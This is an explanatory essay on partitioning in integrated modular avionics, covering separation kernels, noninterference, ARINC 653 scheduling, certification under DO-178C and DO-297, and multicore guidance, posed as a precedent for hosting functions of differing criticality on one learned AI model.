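# Partitioning in Integrated Modular Avionics as a Precedent for Hosting Many Functions on One Learned Model

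## From separate computers to a shared one

In integrated modular avionics (IMA), an aircraft's electronic systems perform several functions, such as steering the aircraft along its route or drawing the weather display, on shared computing modules. Before the 1990s, airliners mostly gave each function its own computer, which engineers call a federated architecture. *AMC 20-170 Integrated modular avionics (IMA)* (2018), guidance from the European aviation regulator EASA, defines a federated system as one consisting mainly of replaceable boxes that each perform one specific function and exchange data over dedicated links or the aircraft's data buses.

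Sharing a computer saves weight, power and spares, but it also allows a fault in one function to affect another. Regulators accepted IMA because engineers found a way to prevent this, called partitioning, which gives each application a protected share of memory, processor time and devices. Other fields have since put many functions on one computing resource. In a general-purpose AI model, that resource is a single set of learned parameters. Whether the avionics solution carries over to such a model depends on what partitioning protects and why aviation needed it.

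### One function, one computer

On a conventional airliner, the autopilot moves the control surfaces to hold a flight path, the autothrottle sets engine thrust to hold a speed, and the yaw damper makes small rudder movements to stop the nose from swinging from side to side. Each function has its own processor, memory and power supply. If the yaw damper's software gets stuck in an endless loop, the yaw damper stops working, but the autopilot keeps running because the loop only takes up time on the yaw damper's processor.

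When each function has its own computer, a fault in one is unlikely to spread to the others because they share so little. Rushby (1999), in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA, called this protection inherent in the architecture. The functions do exchange data, but a designer can write the autopilot to reject a reading that is stale, out of range or at odds with another sensor.

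Giving each function its own computer takes a lot of hardware. Critical functions need several copies of their computer in case one fails, and Rushby gives the typical numbers for the late 1990s: four or more for primary flight control and displays, three for the autopilot and automatic landing, two for flight management and yaw damping, and one for the autothrottle. A large airliner could have as many as 50 processors among its major functions, and each one added expense, installation work, weight, and demand for power and cooling. Each function also typically had its own design of computer, so airlines stocked many kinds of spares and suppliers certified software for hardware that nothing else used. Even with all this hardware, a working processor in one function's computer could not replace a failed one in another's, and a single failed processor might be enough to keep the aircraft on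 the ground.

Building the functions separately also caused a less obvious problem. Pitch and thrust affect each other, because raising the nose slows the aircraft and adding thrust changes its climb. But the autopilot controlled pitch, the autothrottle controlled thrust, and no higher function managed the two together. Rushby quotes the flight-control specialist Lambregts, who called the result "a notorious coupling problem familiar to every pilot". Each system kept disturbing the other, especially in turbulence or windshear, until the aircraft tracked its path poorly and the ride became unacceptable. On older Boeing 747s, the remedy was to switch the autopilot to a mode that held altitude. On later aircraft, engineers reduced the problem to an acceptable level in cruise after difficult and costly work, in part by making the autothrottle respond very gently. Rushby also blames the split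 for some of the many overlapping modes that confuse pilots, and connects such confusion with fatal crashes.

Neither computer is faulty in this example. The disturbance travels through the aircraft itself, which both functions control, so isolating the computers from each other could not stop it. Moving both functions onto one processor would not fix it either, because the two control schemes would still have to be redesigned as one. Rushby claims that the federated division of labor hinders such a redesign and that IMA is the best hope of removing this obstacle. A conservative reply was that experience had validated the federated design and that cheaper hardware would reduce its costs. Rushby thought this reply was too narrow because it ignored how poor coordination affects safety.

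### Assurance levels and the highest-level rule

Suppliers must develop avionics more rigorously when a failure could have worse effects. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets out the current US severity scale, which has five classes of failure and a permitted probability for each. Testing alone cannot show that a complex, integrated system meets those figures, because nobody can test every possible state. The FAA therefore accepts a disciplined development process as a way to limit errors.

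For software, the process comes from an industry standard, DO-178, now in revision C. It has five assurance levels, from A (most rigor) to E (least). *Software partitioning for safety-critical airborne systems in practice* (Keuning, 2000) matches them to the classes of severity as shown in the table below. The table also counts objectives, which are things the developer must show, such as that the tests cover the requirements. For some objectives, someone other than the developer must do the checking. The counts come from *DO-178C Guidance*, a web page by Rapita Systems, which supplies verification tools.

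| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Permitted average probability per flight hour | Objectives in DO-178C | Of these, with an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ or less | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous: large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ or less | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major: significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload | about 10⁻⁵ or less | 62 | 8 |
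| D | Minor: slight loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload | about 10⁻³ or less | 26 | 5 |
| E | No effect on safety | no requirement | 0 | 0 |

The probabilities apply to failures of an aircraft's systems, including hardware. Nobody measures a program's error rate down to one in a billion flight hours, so the level is used in place of that measurement. The more harm a program could do, the more evidence its developers must produce about how they wrote and checked it.

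This scheme is economical as long as each function has its own computer. When two functions share a machine, a fault in one can affect the other. A program of low criticality, which needs less evidence that it is correct, might cause a program of high criticality to fail. Rushby concludes that either every function that shares the resources must meet the level of the most critical one, or partitioning must stop faults from spreading between them.

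An invented module shows what the rule costs. Suppose it hosts three functions:

- An automatic landing function, at Level A, has 10,000 lines of code. An error close to the ground could kill everyone aboard.
- A function that handles text messages between the crew and air traffic control, at Level C, has 30,000 lines.
- A maintenance log that mechanics read after the flight, at Level D, has 60,000 lines.

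In three separate boxes, only the 10,000 lines of landing code need Level A treatment. On one processor with nothing to keep the functions apart, all 100,000 lines must meet Level A, because a bug in the maintenance log could overwrite the landing function's data, or the log could take up too much processor time during landing. The log, which is the largest and least important program on the module, goes from 26 objectives to 71, and even a later change to record one more kind of fault needs Level A work. With partitioning, only the landing code and the partitioning software need Level A, the latter because everything else relies on it.

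The rule also discourages useful additions. Rushby mentions continuous self-tests and messages that merely inform the pilot. Both could improve safety, but a supplier will hesitate to add them if every line of code has to meet Level A.

Rushby advised against letting functions share a computer without partitioning, even when they were already at Level A, as some of his contemporaries had suggested. A fault in one function can damage another while the first keeps running normally, so tests of the faulty function may show nothing wrong. Showing that a program has no unintended effects is also much harder than showing that it does its job. And the shared computer may contain routes between functions that did not exist, or that nobody considered, when the developers gathered their evidence for each function alone.

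Keuning describes how engineers at NLR, the Dutch aerospace laboratory, faced this choice when building a unit to manage a helicopter's flight displays, with software at Levels A, B and E. Raising everything to Level A looked feasible because the less critical parts were fairly small, and the engineers might have done so if only the initial effort had mattered. They chose partitioning because it let them later add or change a maintenance feature without treating it as Level A software. They worried that partitioning would slow the software. One method of protecting memory added up to 50 percent to execution time, which would have ruled partitioning out, but another added well under 5 percent. In the certified unit, partitioning used about 1 percent of the processor's capacity and about 5 percent more memory.

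Spacecraft builders put several applications on one processor earlier than aircraft builders did, according to Bredereke's *A Survey of Time and Space Partitioning for Space Avionics*. They did this by validating all the software to the highest level, which was affordable while the software stayed small. As missions grew more complex, this became steadily more expensive, and the space industry began to look at what aviation had done.

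### The move to shared modules

Accounts differ on where IMA began. Aviation Today's *Integrated Modular Avionics* (2007) reports that some in the industry credited the American F-22 and F-35 fighters, while others pointed to business jets and regional airliners of the late 1980s or early 1990s. Among large airliners, the Boeing 777, which dates from 1995, has the strongest claim to being first. Honeywell's Airplane Information Management System put ten of the aircraft's functions, including flight management, the main displays, thrust management and central maintenance, into two cabinets.

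The 777 offers a real counterpart to the invented module. *Boeing Integrated Avionics Takes Another Step Forward* (Aviation Today, 2003) describes how a data gateway at Level A, flight deck communications at Level C and central maintenance at Level D could share processing hardware while their developers verified each one independently. It is less clear how much of this sharing the aircraft used. Rushby's later slides, *Partitioning and Protection*, list the 777 as a design in which each processor ran a single application. The two accounts can both be right if Honeywell's system permitted sharing that the delivered aircraft did not use.

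Sharing a computer also helped keep aircraft from being grounded. Boeing wanted the 777 to keep flying for ten days after any single failure, with a dispatch rate of up to 99.9 percent. Honeywell met this requirement largely by using standby copies of the software instead of many extra processor modules.

The Boeing 787 took the idea much further. Its common core system, from Smiths Aerospace, hosts up to 80 functions and replaced more than 100 separate boxes, according to Aviation Today's *Boeing 787* (2005). Boeing put the weight saving for the whole avionics suite at 2,000 pounds (907 kg) compared with similar earlier aircraft. That figure dates from before the first flight and includes lighter wiring and newer equipment, so shared processors account for only part of it. On the Airbus A380, certified in December 2006, the platform had 30 modules of eight types hosting 22 software functions.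 Airbus said it had halved the number of different processor units, which helps airlines mainly by letting them stock fewer kinds of spares.

Neither manufacturer put everything on the shared platform. The A380's flight management software stayed on its own computer. The 787's flight controls had their own cabinets and conditioned power supply. A Honeywell manager said the power supply was separate because the flight control system was very highly critical.

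EASA notes that one failure in a shared platform can disturb several functions at once, that a fault may spread between functions, and that identical modules may all fail together because they contain the same design error. Applications from different suppliers, each verified alone, may also behave unexpectedly when they run side by side. EASA therefore requires the applicant to show that functions on the shared platform are as isolated and independent as they would be in a federated architecture, the arrangement that IMA replaced. *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)*, a draft FAA circular, sets the same test.

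### Learned models as a shared resource

A learned model is a program whose behavior comes mostly from numbers, called weights, that developers set by training rather than by hand. They run huge amounts of data, often text, through the model and adjust each weight slightly to improve the model's predictions. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more. The weights normally stay fixed after training, and every request runs through the same set.

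Each request has its own context, which is the text and other input the model processes for that request. It includes the user's instructions, any documents that came with them and the output so far. A request for a poem and a request for a tax calculation differ only in their context. Operators process requests from different users together in a batch to make good use of expensive hardware.

Developers can also train a finished model further on a narrower set of data, such as legal documents or a company's own code. This is called fine-tuning, and it changes the model's weights.

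Some models are mixtures of experts. Their layers contain many sub-networks, the experts, and a small component called a router saves computation by activating only a few of them for each piece of text. Despite the name, ordinary training does not assign one expert to law and another to chemistry.

A single model of this kind may draft a press release, write code for a payroll system and advise an operator in the control room of a chemical plant. These uses differ in criticality as much as an aircraft's maintenance log and its automatic landing do, since bad advice in the control room could kill people. Aviation found two acceptable ways to host such a mixture on one computer. Developers can develop everything to the highest level, or they can keep the functions far enough apart that a fault in one cannot reach another. It is not yet known whether anyone can build that kind of separation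 when the functions share the learned computation itself, with the same weights producing both the press release and the advice.

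## Dividing one processor in space and time, 1981 to 2005

Partitioning grew out of research on computer security. Around 1980, military customers wanted one computer to handle secret and unclassified data together without leaks, so researchers looked for ways to make each program on a shared machine behave as though it had its own. Avionics engineers later wanted similar separation to contain faults. They also had to control timing, because an autopilot command that arrives late can do as much harm as a wrong one.

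### The separation kernel

A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls the hardware for all other programs. The secure systems of the time relied on a kernel that enforced a single policy everywhere, under which a program could not read data classified above its own level or write data to a lower one. Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, used the example of a printer to show the problem with this policy. The program that manages the print queue has to read files at every level, so it runs at the highest. It should delete an unclassified file after printing it, but deleting counts as writing to a lower level, which the kernel forbids. Designers therefore declared the print program "trusted" and let it break the rule. They then had to verify the print program as well as the kernel, and nobody had worked out what to prove about the two together.

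Rushby proposed designing a system as if each component had its own computer, with wires only between components that need to communicate. A separation kernel then reproduces this arrangement on one real processor, giving each component an environment indistinguishable from a separate machine. The kernel contains no security policy. A rule such as which files the printing component may delete belongs to that component, and engineers can check it there.

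The permitted connections between components matter as much as their separation. One of Rushby's examples is a device that encrypts traffic between a computer and a network. One component handles readable text from the computer, and it sends message contents through an encryption unit to another component that handles the network side. The network needs each packet's address in readable form, so a second route carries addresses around the encryption unit, and a small program on that route checks for anything else. The two components must be able to communicate, but only by these two routes.

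Rushby suggested proving that no other route exists by cutting the wires on paper. If components A and B communicate through a shared memory area X, the verifier replaces X with X1 in A's program and X2 in B's. If A and B are then completely isolated, X was the only channel between them. Jeremy Jacob pointed out in 1989 that this method does not rule out unwanted information travelling along a permitted channel.

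A small separation kernel, the Secure User Environment, was already running on a PDP-11/34 minicomputer. Engineers at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment in England had built it, and it took up about 5,000 words of memory. It gave each program a fixed area of memory and its own devices, and did little else except pass on interrupts, the signals devices send when they need the processor. It could not take the processor back from a program. Each program ran until it gave up the processor voluntarily, so one stuck in a loop would have stopped all the others. Rushby treated this as a matter of reliability, not security. That was reasonable for a machine with a single job, but an aircraft computer with several jobs could not depend on each program giving up the processor.

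### Noninterference

In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined separation without referring to any mechanism. Under their definition, one group does not interfere with another if nothing the first does affects what the second can see. This is a policy, or requirement, and a separate model describes the system. Verifying the system means showing that it meets the policy, according to Purdue University's lecture slides *Noninterference*.

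Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, formally models the system as a machine that starts in a state s₀. Each action changes the state and returns an output.

- run(s₀, α) is the state that the machine reaches after a sequence of actions α.
- output(s, a) is what action a returns when the machine is in state s.
- dom(a) is the domain, such as a user or a program, that performs a.
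- purge(α, d) is what remains of α after deleting every action by a domain that must not interfere with d.

The system is secure if, for every sequence α and every action a,

output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α, dom(a))), a).

The invented module hosts an automatic landing function, a text-message function and a maintenance log, and the log must not interfere with landing. In one possible history, the landing function stores a target height, the log writes two records, the landing function changes the target, and the log writes a third record. When the landing function then reads its target, it must get the same answer as if the log had written nothing. This equality must hold for every possible history, including those in which a faulty log performs nonsensical actions, so nobody needs to list the faults in advance.

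Nobody can check all these histories one at a time either. Goguen and Meseguer therefore proved what they called an unwinding theorem, which reduces the problem to single actions. In Rushby's version, the verifier decides which states "look the same" to a domain d, and then shows three things:

- If two states look the same to d, any action by d returns the same output in both.
- If two states look the same to d, they still look the same to d after the same action in both.
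- An action by a domain that must not interfere with d leaves the state looking the same to d.

If these conditions hold for every domain, the equation follows for histories of any length. But the equation does not include time, so it would still hold if a log delayed the landing function by half a second without changing any answer.

### Two Gold Standards

Rushby's 1999 report applied these ideas to aircraft and set a standard for how good partitioning has to be. Under this Gold Standard, a partitioned system should contain faults as effectively as an ideal system in which every partition has its own processor and devices, and all messages between partitions travel on dedicated lines.

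That gives platform designers and certifiers a benchmark, but it is less useful to a company that writes one of the functions. The ideal system is imaginary, so the company can test its software only on the shared platform. The Alternative Gold Standard therefore refers only to that platform. It requires that the software in other partitions has no effect on how the software in a given partition behaves or performs. Rushby credits this standard to the avionics manufacturer Rockwell Collins in *Partitioning and Protection Breakout Session*.

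Suppose the text-message function works correctly on the platform while the other partitions are empty. If the Alternative Gold Standard holds, it will still work correctly when they are filled, even with faulty software. The supplier can therefore develop, test and certify the function on the real platform before the other suppliers have finished theirs. Without this guarantee, a test would be valid only for the software in the other partitions at the time. If ten functions each go through five versions, there are 50 versions to test separately, but nearly ten million combinations.

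Few functions are completely independent, though. The landing function needs airspeed readings from an air-data program in another partition. Until that program is installed, testers fill its partition with a stub, a small program that supplies made-up data. Once the real program runs, it affects the landing function as intended, so the standard needs an exception that allows only intended messages.

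Noninterference does not distinguish between sending a reading and overwriting private memory. If the policy lets the air-data program interfere with the landing function, it may do so in any way. A more elaborate version treats the message buffer as a third party, so that the air-data program may affect the buffer and the buffer may affect the landing function, but the air-data program may not affect the landing function directly. Rushby found the extra party artificial. He argued in the 1999 report that partitioning should need something simpler, because a violation happens at a particular moment in a particular run, whereas noninterference is a statement about whole sets of runs.

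Certifiers have also considered a weaker requirement. In a position paper that Rushby's slides summarize, the certification authorities' software team calls a component strictly protected from another if nothing the other does affects its operation, and safely protected if nothing the other does affects its safety properties. If a maintenance log made a cabin display flicker, the display might be safely protected from the log but not strictly protected.

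### Keeping memory and devices apart

Space partitioning stops a faulty program from altering another program's code, data or devices. Time partitioning protects the service each program gets from the processor and other shared resources.

Designers usually enforce space partitioning with a memory management unit (MMU), a circuit that checks each memory address a program uses against a table of permitted addresses. Applications run in the processor's user mode, where they cannot change the table. The kernel runs in supervisor mode and fills in the table so that the partitions' memory overlaps only in any areas set aside for messages. The MMU blocks any write by the maintenance log to the landing function's area, and control passes to the kernel.

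The table can also protect many devices, because programs on most modern processors operate a device by writing to particular memory addresses. But some devices, such as disk controllers, may copy data directly into memory without going through the MMU, so a faulty program could tell one to overwrite another partition. The Secure User Environment excluded such devices. Rushby's 1999 report suggests limiting the addresses they can reach, for instance by cutting some of their address lines.

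Shared devices need more care, because a faulty program could send a command that disables the device for every program. The report recommends giving such a device its own management partition, which checks commands before passing them on. It cites the loss of the Clementine spacecraft. A software fault sent garbage over an unprotected data line, and an attached device read it as a command to fire all the thrusters without limit.

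A fault in the kernel could break the separation between partitions, so designers try to keep the kernel small. If all partitions share a full operating system, their separation depends on all of that system's code. It is safer to give each partition its own copy of services such as file handling and leave only protection and switching to the kernel. Designers can also do without the MMU by adding instructions to each program that check its memory addresses as it runs. Rushby reports a 4 percent overhead for this method, but engineers then have to analyze every program instead of one kernel.

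### Switching from one partition to another

A single-core processor runs one partition at a time. It holds intermediate results, settings and the address of the next instruction in small internal stores called registers. All partitions use the same registers, so the kernel has to deal with their contents whenever it switches partitions.

In what Rushby calls the restoration model, the kernel saves the registers to memory reserved for the outgoing partition and loads the values it saved earlier for the incoming one. The incoming program then resumes at the instruction where it stopped. In the restart model, each program finishes its work before its time slot ends and starts from a fixed point in its next slot. The kernel only has to set a few registers to known values, which is quicker than saving and restoring them all.

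In both models, a program's behavior after the switch must not depend on anything outside its partition. Kernel developers can easily break this rule by overlooking a minor register, such as one that controls how the processor rounds fractions. If the maintenance log changes that setting and the kernel does not restore it, the landing function will calculate slightly different numbers, even though the log never accessed the landing function's memory.

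Under the restart model, two partitions can share a scratch area of memory if the programmers of both have made sure that leftover data there does no harm. A security engineer would object that one program could read what the other left behind, but avionics engineers can accept the sharing because they trust a correctly working program not to read that data. Under the restoration model, the same sharing would be dangerous because the kernel could interrupt a program halfway through a calculation and let another one overwrite its scratch data.

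### A schedule for three functions

ARINC 653, an industry standard that first appeared in 1996, gave these ideas a common form. It defines the interface between applications and a partitioning operating system. *Event-based Formalization of Safety-critical Operating System Standards* (Zhao, Yang and Sanán, 2015) names VxWorks 653, INTEGRITY-178B and PikeOS among the products that follow it. The standard uses two levels of scheduling. The operating system gives each partition fixed windows within a repeating period called the major frame. Within its windows, each partition schedules its own tasks, which the standard calls processes, by priority.

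The table shows an invented schedule with a major frame of 100 milliseconds (ms). The landing function has two windows because it must correct the aircraft's path every 50 ms.

| Time in the frame | Partition | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 ms | Automatic landing (Level A) | 20 ms |
| 20–50 ms | Text messages (Level C) | 30 ms |
| 50–70 ms | Automatic landing (Level A) | 20 ms |
| 70–95 ms | Maintenance log (Level D) | 25 ms |
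| 95–100 ms | Spare | 5 ms |

Suppose a garbled message sends the text-message program into an endless loop at 31 ms. The kernel had set a timer for 50 ms when the program's window began, and only code in supervisor mode can switch that timer off. At 50 ms the timer interrupts the processor, and the kernel saves the program's registers and starts the landing function on time. The text-message function loses the last 19 ms of its own window, without taking any time from the other functions. In the restoration model, the loop resumes at 120 ms and wastes 30 ms of every frame until something stops it. In the restart model, the program starts over at 120 ms, which helps unless the garbled message is still waiting.

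Without the timer, the landing function would never run again. A kernel that let the text-message program finish late could also be dangerous. If the program took 12 ms too long, the landing function would start at 62 ms instead of 50 ms. Software that estimates the rate of descent from two height readings, assuming they are 50 ms apart, would then overestimate the rate by about a quarter.

Even when the processor keeps to the timetable, a partition can lose working time to interrupts meant for another partition. Suppose the radio interrupts the processor whenever data arrives for the text-message function, and the kernel needs 20 microseconds to note each interrupt. If a faulty radio sends 500 interrupts between 50 and 70 ms, the landing function loses 10 ms, half of its window. Rushby therefore argues that, under a fixed schedule, either a partition should check its devices for new data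 during its own turn, or the processor should hold back their interrupts until then.

A fixed schedule can delay data and waste processor time. Data that arrives for the text-message function at 51 ms has to wait 69 ms for its next window, and if the maintenance log finishes early, the rest of its window goes unused. A kernel could instead decide which task is most urgent as it runs, and limit each partition's total time. That limit has to include the time spent switching. Otherwise a faulty partition could use its share in thousands of tiny bursts, and the switches would take time from the other partitions. Scheduling by priority caused trouble on the 1997 Mars Pathfinder mission, where low-priority tasks held up more urgent ones and communication between the lander and its rover broke down, although engineers already knew a remedy. Rushby thought that either approach could provide adequate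 partitioning, but a fixed schedule makes it simpler to show that every function gets its time.

### Ports and health monitoring

Partitions under ARINC 653 exchange data through ports. The air-data program writes a reading to its own port, and the operating system carries it along a channel to one of the landing function's ports. The people who configure the system fix these channels in advance, so a faulty program cannot open a new one. A sampling port keeps only the latest message, which suits airspeed, while text from air traffic control is better suited to a queuing port, which keeps messages in order.

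Rushby adds that each pair of partitions should have its own buffer, since otherwise one sender could overwrite another's message to the same receiver. A partition should also never have to wait for another to answer, because the other may be faulty. Readings also go out of date, so Hermann Kopetz, a specialist in real-time systems, proposed that the sender attach an expiry time. If oil temperature changes by at most 1 percent of its range per second and the receiver needs it to within 0.5 percent, the reading is good for 500 ms. The sender's programmers usually know how fast their sensor's readings can change, so the receiver's programmers do not have to.

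Health monitoring in an ARINC 653 system uses tables that match each kind of error with a response, at the level of the process, the partition or the whole module. A partition can also have an error handler, a process that takes priority over all others in the partition. In the example, the text-message process might have a deadline at 48 ms. If it misses the deadline, the error handler starts, stops the looping process and discards the garbled message in the last 2 ms of the partition's own window. If the partition has no handler, or the handler itself caused the error, the system takes the action listed for the partition in the table, such as a restart. For some errors, the response is to shut down the whole module, which stops every function on it. Whoever fills in the tables must therefore ensure that a minor function's error cannot trigger that response.

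### What partitioning does not cover

Partitioning does not protect a function if its processor fails. If the invented module's processor burns out, landing, text messages and the maintenance log all stop. Rushby points out that a function with its own computer is just as exposed to the failure of that computer. Partitioning deals only with the danger that sharing adds. Engineers still guard against hardware failures with extra copies of the computer, and the safety analysis has to consider losing all three functions at once.

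Engineers would put two functions on one processor only if losing both could not be catastrophic. Rushby argues that the functions still need partitioning, because a malfunction is often worse than a loss. A control function with corrupted data may keep sending wrong commands, whereas a dead processor sends none. By Rushby's account, the spacecraft Phobos I was lost after the memory set aside for keyboard input overflowed into the memory of a critical flight-control function. A memory management unit (MMU) that kept the two areas separate would have blocked the overflow.

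Partitioning also does not protect against errors in the kernel. On the Magellan probe to Venus, a flaw in the kernel's design sent a program into a loop that did nothing except reset the watchdog timer, the device meant to catch such loops. Rushby concludes that these core mechanisms "simply have to be correct".

### Accepting a system in parts

Partitioning changed how companies could divide the work of certification. In November 2005 the standards body RTCA published DO-297, a guide to developing and certifying IMA systems. EASA accepts its European twin, ED-124, as a means of compliance, and the FAA's draft circular on IMA builds on DO-297. The guide assigns responsibilities to several parties:

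- The platform supplier provides the shared hardware and basic software.
- Application suppliers write the functions.
- The system integrator puts the applications on the platform and sets the schedule and channels.
- The certification applicant shows the authority that the installed system complies with the rules.
- The maintenance organization keeps the system in approved condition during service.

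An FAA report on integrating such systems adds the operating system's supplier and discusses partitioning in its chapter on platform and operating system suppliers.

The central idea of DO-297 is incremental acceptance, which means the authority does not have to start again at each stage. *Incremental Assurance of Multicore Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)* (Matthews and VanderLeest, 2021) quotes the guide's definition, a "process for obtaining credit toward approval and certification" for a module, an application or a system that is not yet on an aircraft. For the invented module, the platform supplier would first present evidence that the partitioning works. The supplier of the text-message function would then show that it meets Level C on that platform, with stubs in the other partitions. Finally, the integrator would combine the functions and test what remains, mainly the messages between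 them and the schedule and memory settings.

Suppose the airline later wants a better maintenance log. If the new log fits into the same memory and the same 25 ms window, its supplier needs new evidence for the log, but the evidence for the landing function remains valid. If the log needs 35 ms, the spare 5 ms are not enough, so the integrator has to take time from another function, whose timing evidence then needs review. The savings therefore depend on both partitioning and how much spare time the integrator left in the first schedule. They also depend on the platform. Matthews and VanderLeest note that the guide dates from before avionics used multicore processors, on which partitions can run at the same time and slow each other down.

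### What conformance and formal proofs establish

A supplier can test an operating system for conformance to ARINC 653 to show that its services behave as the standard requires. For example, a request to send a message must deliver the message or return the right error code. Passing does not prove robust partitioning, the regulators' later term for separation in space and time that meets set definitions. An operating system could answer every request correctly and still fail to restore the rounding setting, or let a disk controller write anywhere in memory. Such faults lie in the kernel, the processor and the configuration, which the standard covers only briefly. Zhao and colleagues counted 9 pages on process management in the 2010 edition of its main part, and a tenth of a page on memory management. The standard defines no memory services, because the configuration fixes each partition's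 memory before the system starts.

Showing that a design separates its partitions requires stating the requirement precisely and proving that the design meets it. Ben Di Vito did this in *A Formal Model of Partitioning for Integrated Modular Avionics*, a report for NASA from August 1998. The model adapts methods from computer security and compares what an application does on the shared computer with what it would do on a computer of its own. Di Vito wrote the requirement in the language of PVS, a program for checking proofs, and applied it to three simplified designs. Such a proof is direct evidence of partitioning, but only as far as the simplified design matches the real machine. In 1999, Rushby considered the model significant progress but still named a mathematical framework as the field's greatest need, especially for time partitioning.

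Zhao and colleagues examined the standard itself. They used Event-B, which describes a system as a set of events, each defined by when it can occur and what it changes. ARINC 653 describes its services twice, in ordinary prose and in a more exact notation similar to program code. The researchers modeled both descriptions, including all 57 services, and tried to prove that the two agreed and that 27 safety properties always held. One such property is that a queue never contains more messages than its limit. Software automatically proved 83 percent of the almost 1,800 resulting statements, and the researchers guided the proofs of the rest.

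Where a proof failed, they went back to the standard to find out why, and they discovered six errors. Three were in the code-like descriptions of services:

- A process can be waiting for a delayed start when another process suspends and then resumes it. It should go on waiting until the delay is over, but the description makes it ready to run at once.
- A process that tries to send a message to a full queue has to wait for space. When space becomes free in time, the description lets the process continue but never puts its message in the queue, so the message is lost.
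- When a process receives a message from a buffer within its partition, the description does not remove the message. The buffer may therefore stay full.

The other three were gaps in the prose, which left out some of the ways a process can change state. The code-like descriptions were correct in those cases.

Programmers who followed the faulty descriptions would build a system that loses messages, and testers who relied on the same text might approve it. But none of the six errors lets one partition write into another's memory or run in another's time window. The proofs were unlikely to reveal such an error because the model leaves out the details of switching between partitions. It also omits operating system startup and any guarantee that a waiting process will eventually get its turn. To check the switching, engineers have to examine a particular kernel on a particular processor. Zhao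 and colleagues list several projects that do this, including work on PikeOS, INTEGRITY-178B and the AAMP7G, a Rockwell Collins microprocessor with partitioning built into the hardware.

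## Rules for multicore processors, 2014 to 2024

Partitioning on a single-core processor relies on only one program running at a time. A multicore processor has two or more cores on one chip, which can run separate programs at the same time. Partitions on different cores can therefore slow each other down even if neither can access the other's memory. Certification authorities first published a position on this problem in 2014, and the FAA issued its current guidance in January 2024.

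### Why a correct schedule no longer isolates partitions

Suppose the supplier of the invented module replaces its processor with a three-core one. The automatic landing function (Level A) runs on the first core, the text-message function (Level C) on the second and the maintenance log (Level D) on the third. Each core follows a correct ARINC 653 schedule, and the memory management unit still blocks any write into another partition's memory.

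The cores still share much of the chip. They often share main memory and a cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. They also share the interconnect, the circuitry that carries requests from the cores to memory and devices and decides their order. If the log starts copying thousands of old records, its data may push the landing function's data out of the cache. The landing function then has to fetch its data from main memory, where its requests wait behind the log's. It calculates the same commands but finishes later.

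Rapita Systems explains that an ARINC 653 schedule is enough to isolate partitions on one core but not on several. Regulators describe much the same problem. The FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024) says that a program can take much longer to run alongside others than alone because it has to wait for shared resources, even when the programs exchange no data. The interconnect may also change the order in which it carries out requests. CAST's *Multi-core Processors* (2016), a position paper by an international group of certification authorities, adds that if demand exceeds what the chip can supply, some requests fail and a program does not get its data.

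Avionics suppliers could not easily avoid multicore processors. CAST expected many single-core processors to become obsolete, and multicore chips offered more speed and room for more functions in one box. Sharp, Standish and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a multi-core certification Job-Aid for AMC 20-193*, date the first multicore processor to 2001 and the use of multicore processors in aircraft to about 20 years later. By then phones, cars and data centers drove the processor market, and aerospace companies had little influence over the chips they could buy. Most of those chips are designed for fast calculation rather than the predictable timing that avionics engineers need.

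DO-178C, the existing software standard, predates the use of multicore processors in civil aircraft and assumes that a processor runs its software in sequence. It did not require developers to show that programs running together on several cores would all finish on time.

### From position paper to joint guidance

The Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST) released its first paper on multicore processors, CAST-32, in 2014. A revision, CAST-32A, followed in November 2016 and reorganized 24 objectives into 10. According to the FAA's web page *Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST)*, the group's papers are neither policy nor guidance. Applicants who wanted to use CAST-32A on a project had to discuss it with the certification authority first.

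In Europe, EASA handled multicore processors through a certification review item, a document for settling an issue within a certification project. EASA's *Explanatory Note to Decision 2022/001/R* (2022) records that it aligned this document with the FAA in 2015 and, after good experience in projects, decided to make it formal guidance. Aviation Today's *EASA and FAA to Issue Further Guidance on Multicore Certification This Year* (2020) reported that the joint text would appear in 2020, but the public consultation only began that October. EASA issued AMC 20-193 on January 26, 2022, and the FAA issued its counterpart, AC 20-193, on January 8, 2024. Sharp and colleagues find that AMC 20-193 refines CAST-32A without changing its position.

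Neither document is law. AMC stands for "acceptable means of compliance", and EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022) offers "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of meeting the airworthiness rules. An applicant may propose another method but must show an equivalent level of safety and obtain EASA's approval. The FAA states that its advisory circular does not have the force of law. However, Sharp and colleagues call AMC 20-193 the de facto means of compliance in civil aviation, and report that the UK's military regulator now expects it for design changes involving multicore processors.

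The guidance applies when at least two cores are active and at least one application, or the hardware itself, is at Level A, B or C. It therefore covers the whole invented module, although the log is only at Level D. When a commenter asked why the guidance excludes processors with nothing above Level D, EASA replied that the extra work would be out of proportion to the minor effects of a failure. The exchange appears in EASA's *Comment-Response Document (CRD) 2020-09* (2022), which collects its answers to the consultation.

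Two arrangements of cores are exempt:

- **Lockstep cores** run the same software on the same data so that the system can compare their results. CAST reasoned that these chips lack the shared memory and cache that cause interference, and that the comparison would reveal any interference that did occur.
- **Cores linked only by conventional data buses** are similar enough to separate processors that existing guidance covers them.

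### What robust partitioning means on several cores

Both agencies define an interference channel as "a platform property that may cause interference between software applications or ...". The platform is the processor and its operating system or hypervisor (software that lets several operating systems share one machine). The shared cache in the example is an interference channel even if the log has never delayed the landing function. Platform software can also create a channel, for instance if programs on two cores have to wait for the same operating system service.

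Robust partitioning consists of robust resource partitioning and robust time partitioning. The first extends the older idea of space partitioning and has three conditions:

- Partitions cannot contaminate the areas where other partitions store their code, data, or input and output. The log cannot overwrite the landing function's target height.
- Partitions cannot consume more than their allocations of shared resources. If the log's allocation is a quarter of the cache, it cannot fill half.
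- Failures of hardware that only one partition uses cannot harm other partitions. If the text-message function's radio starts sending a constant stream of interrupts, the landing function must not suffer.

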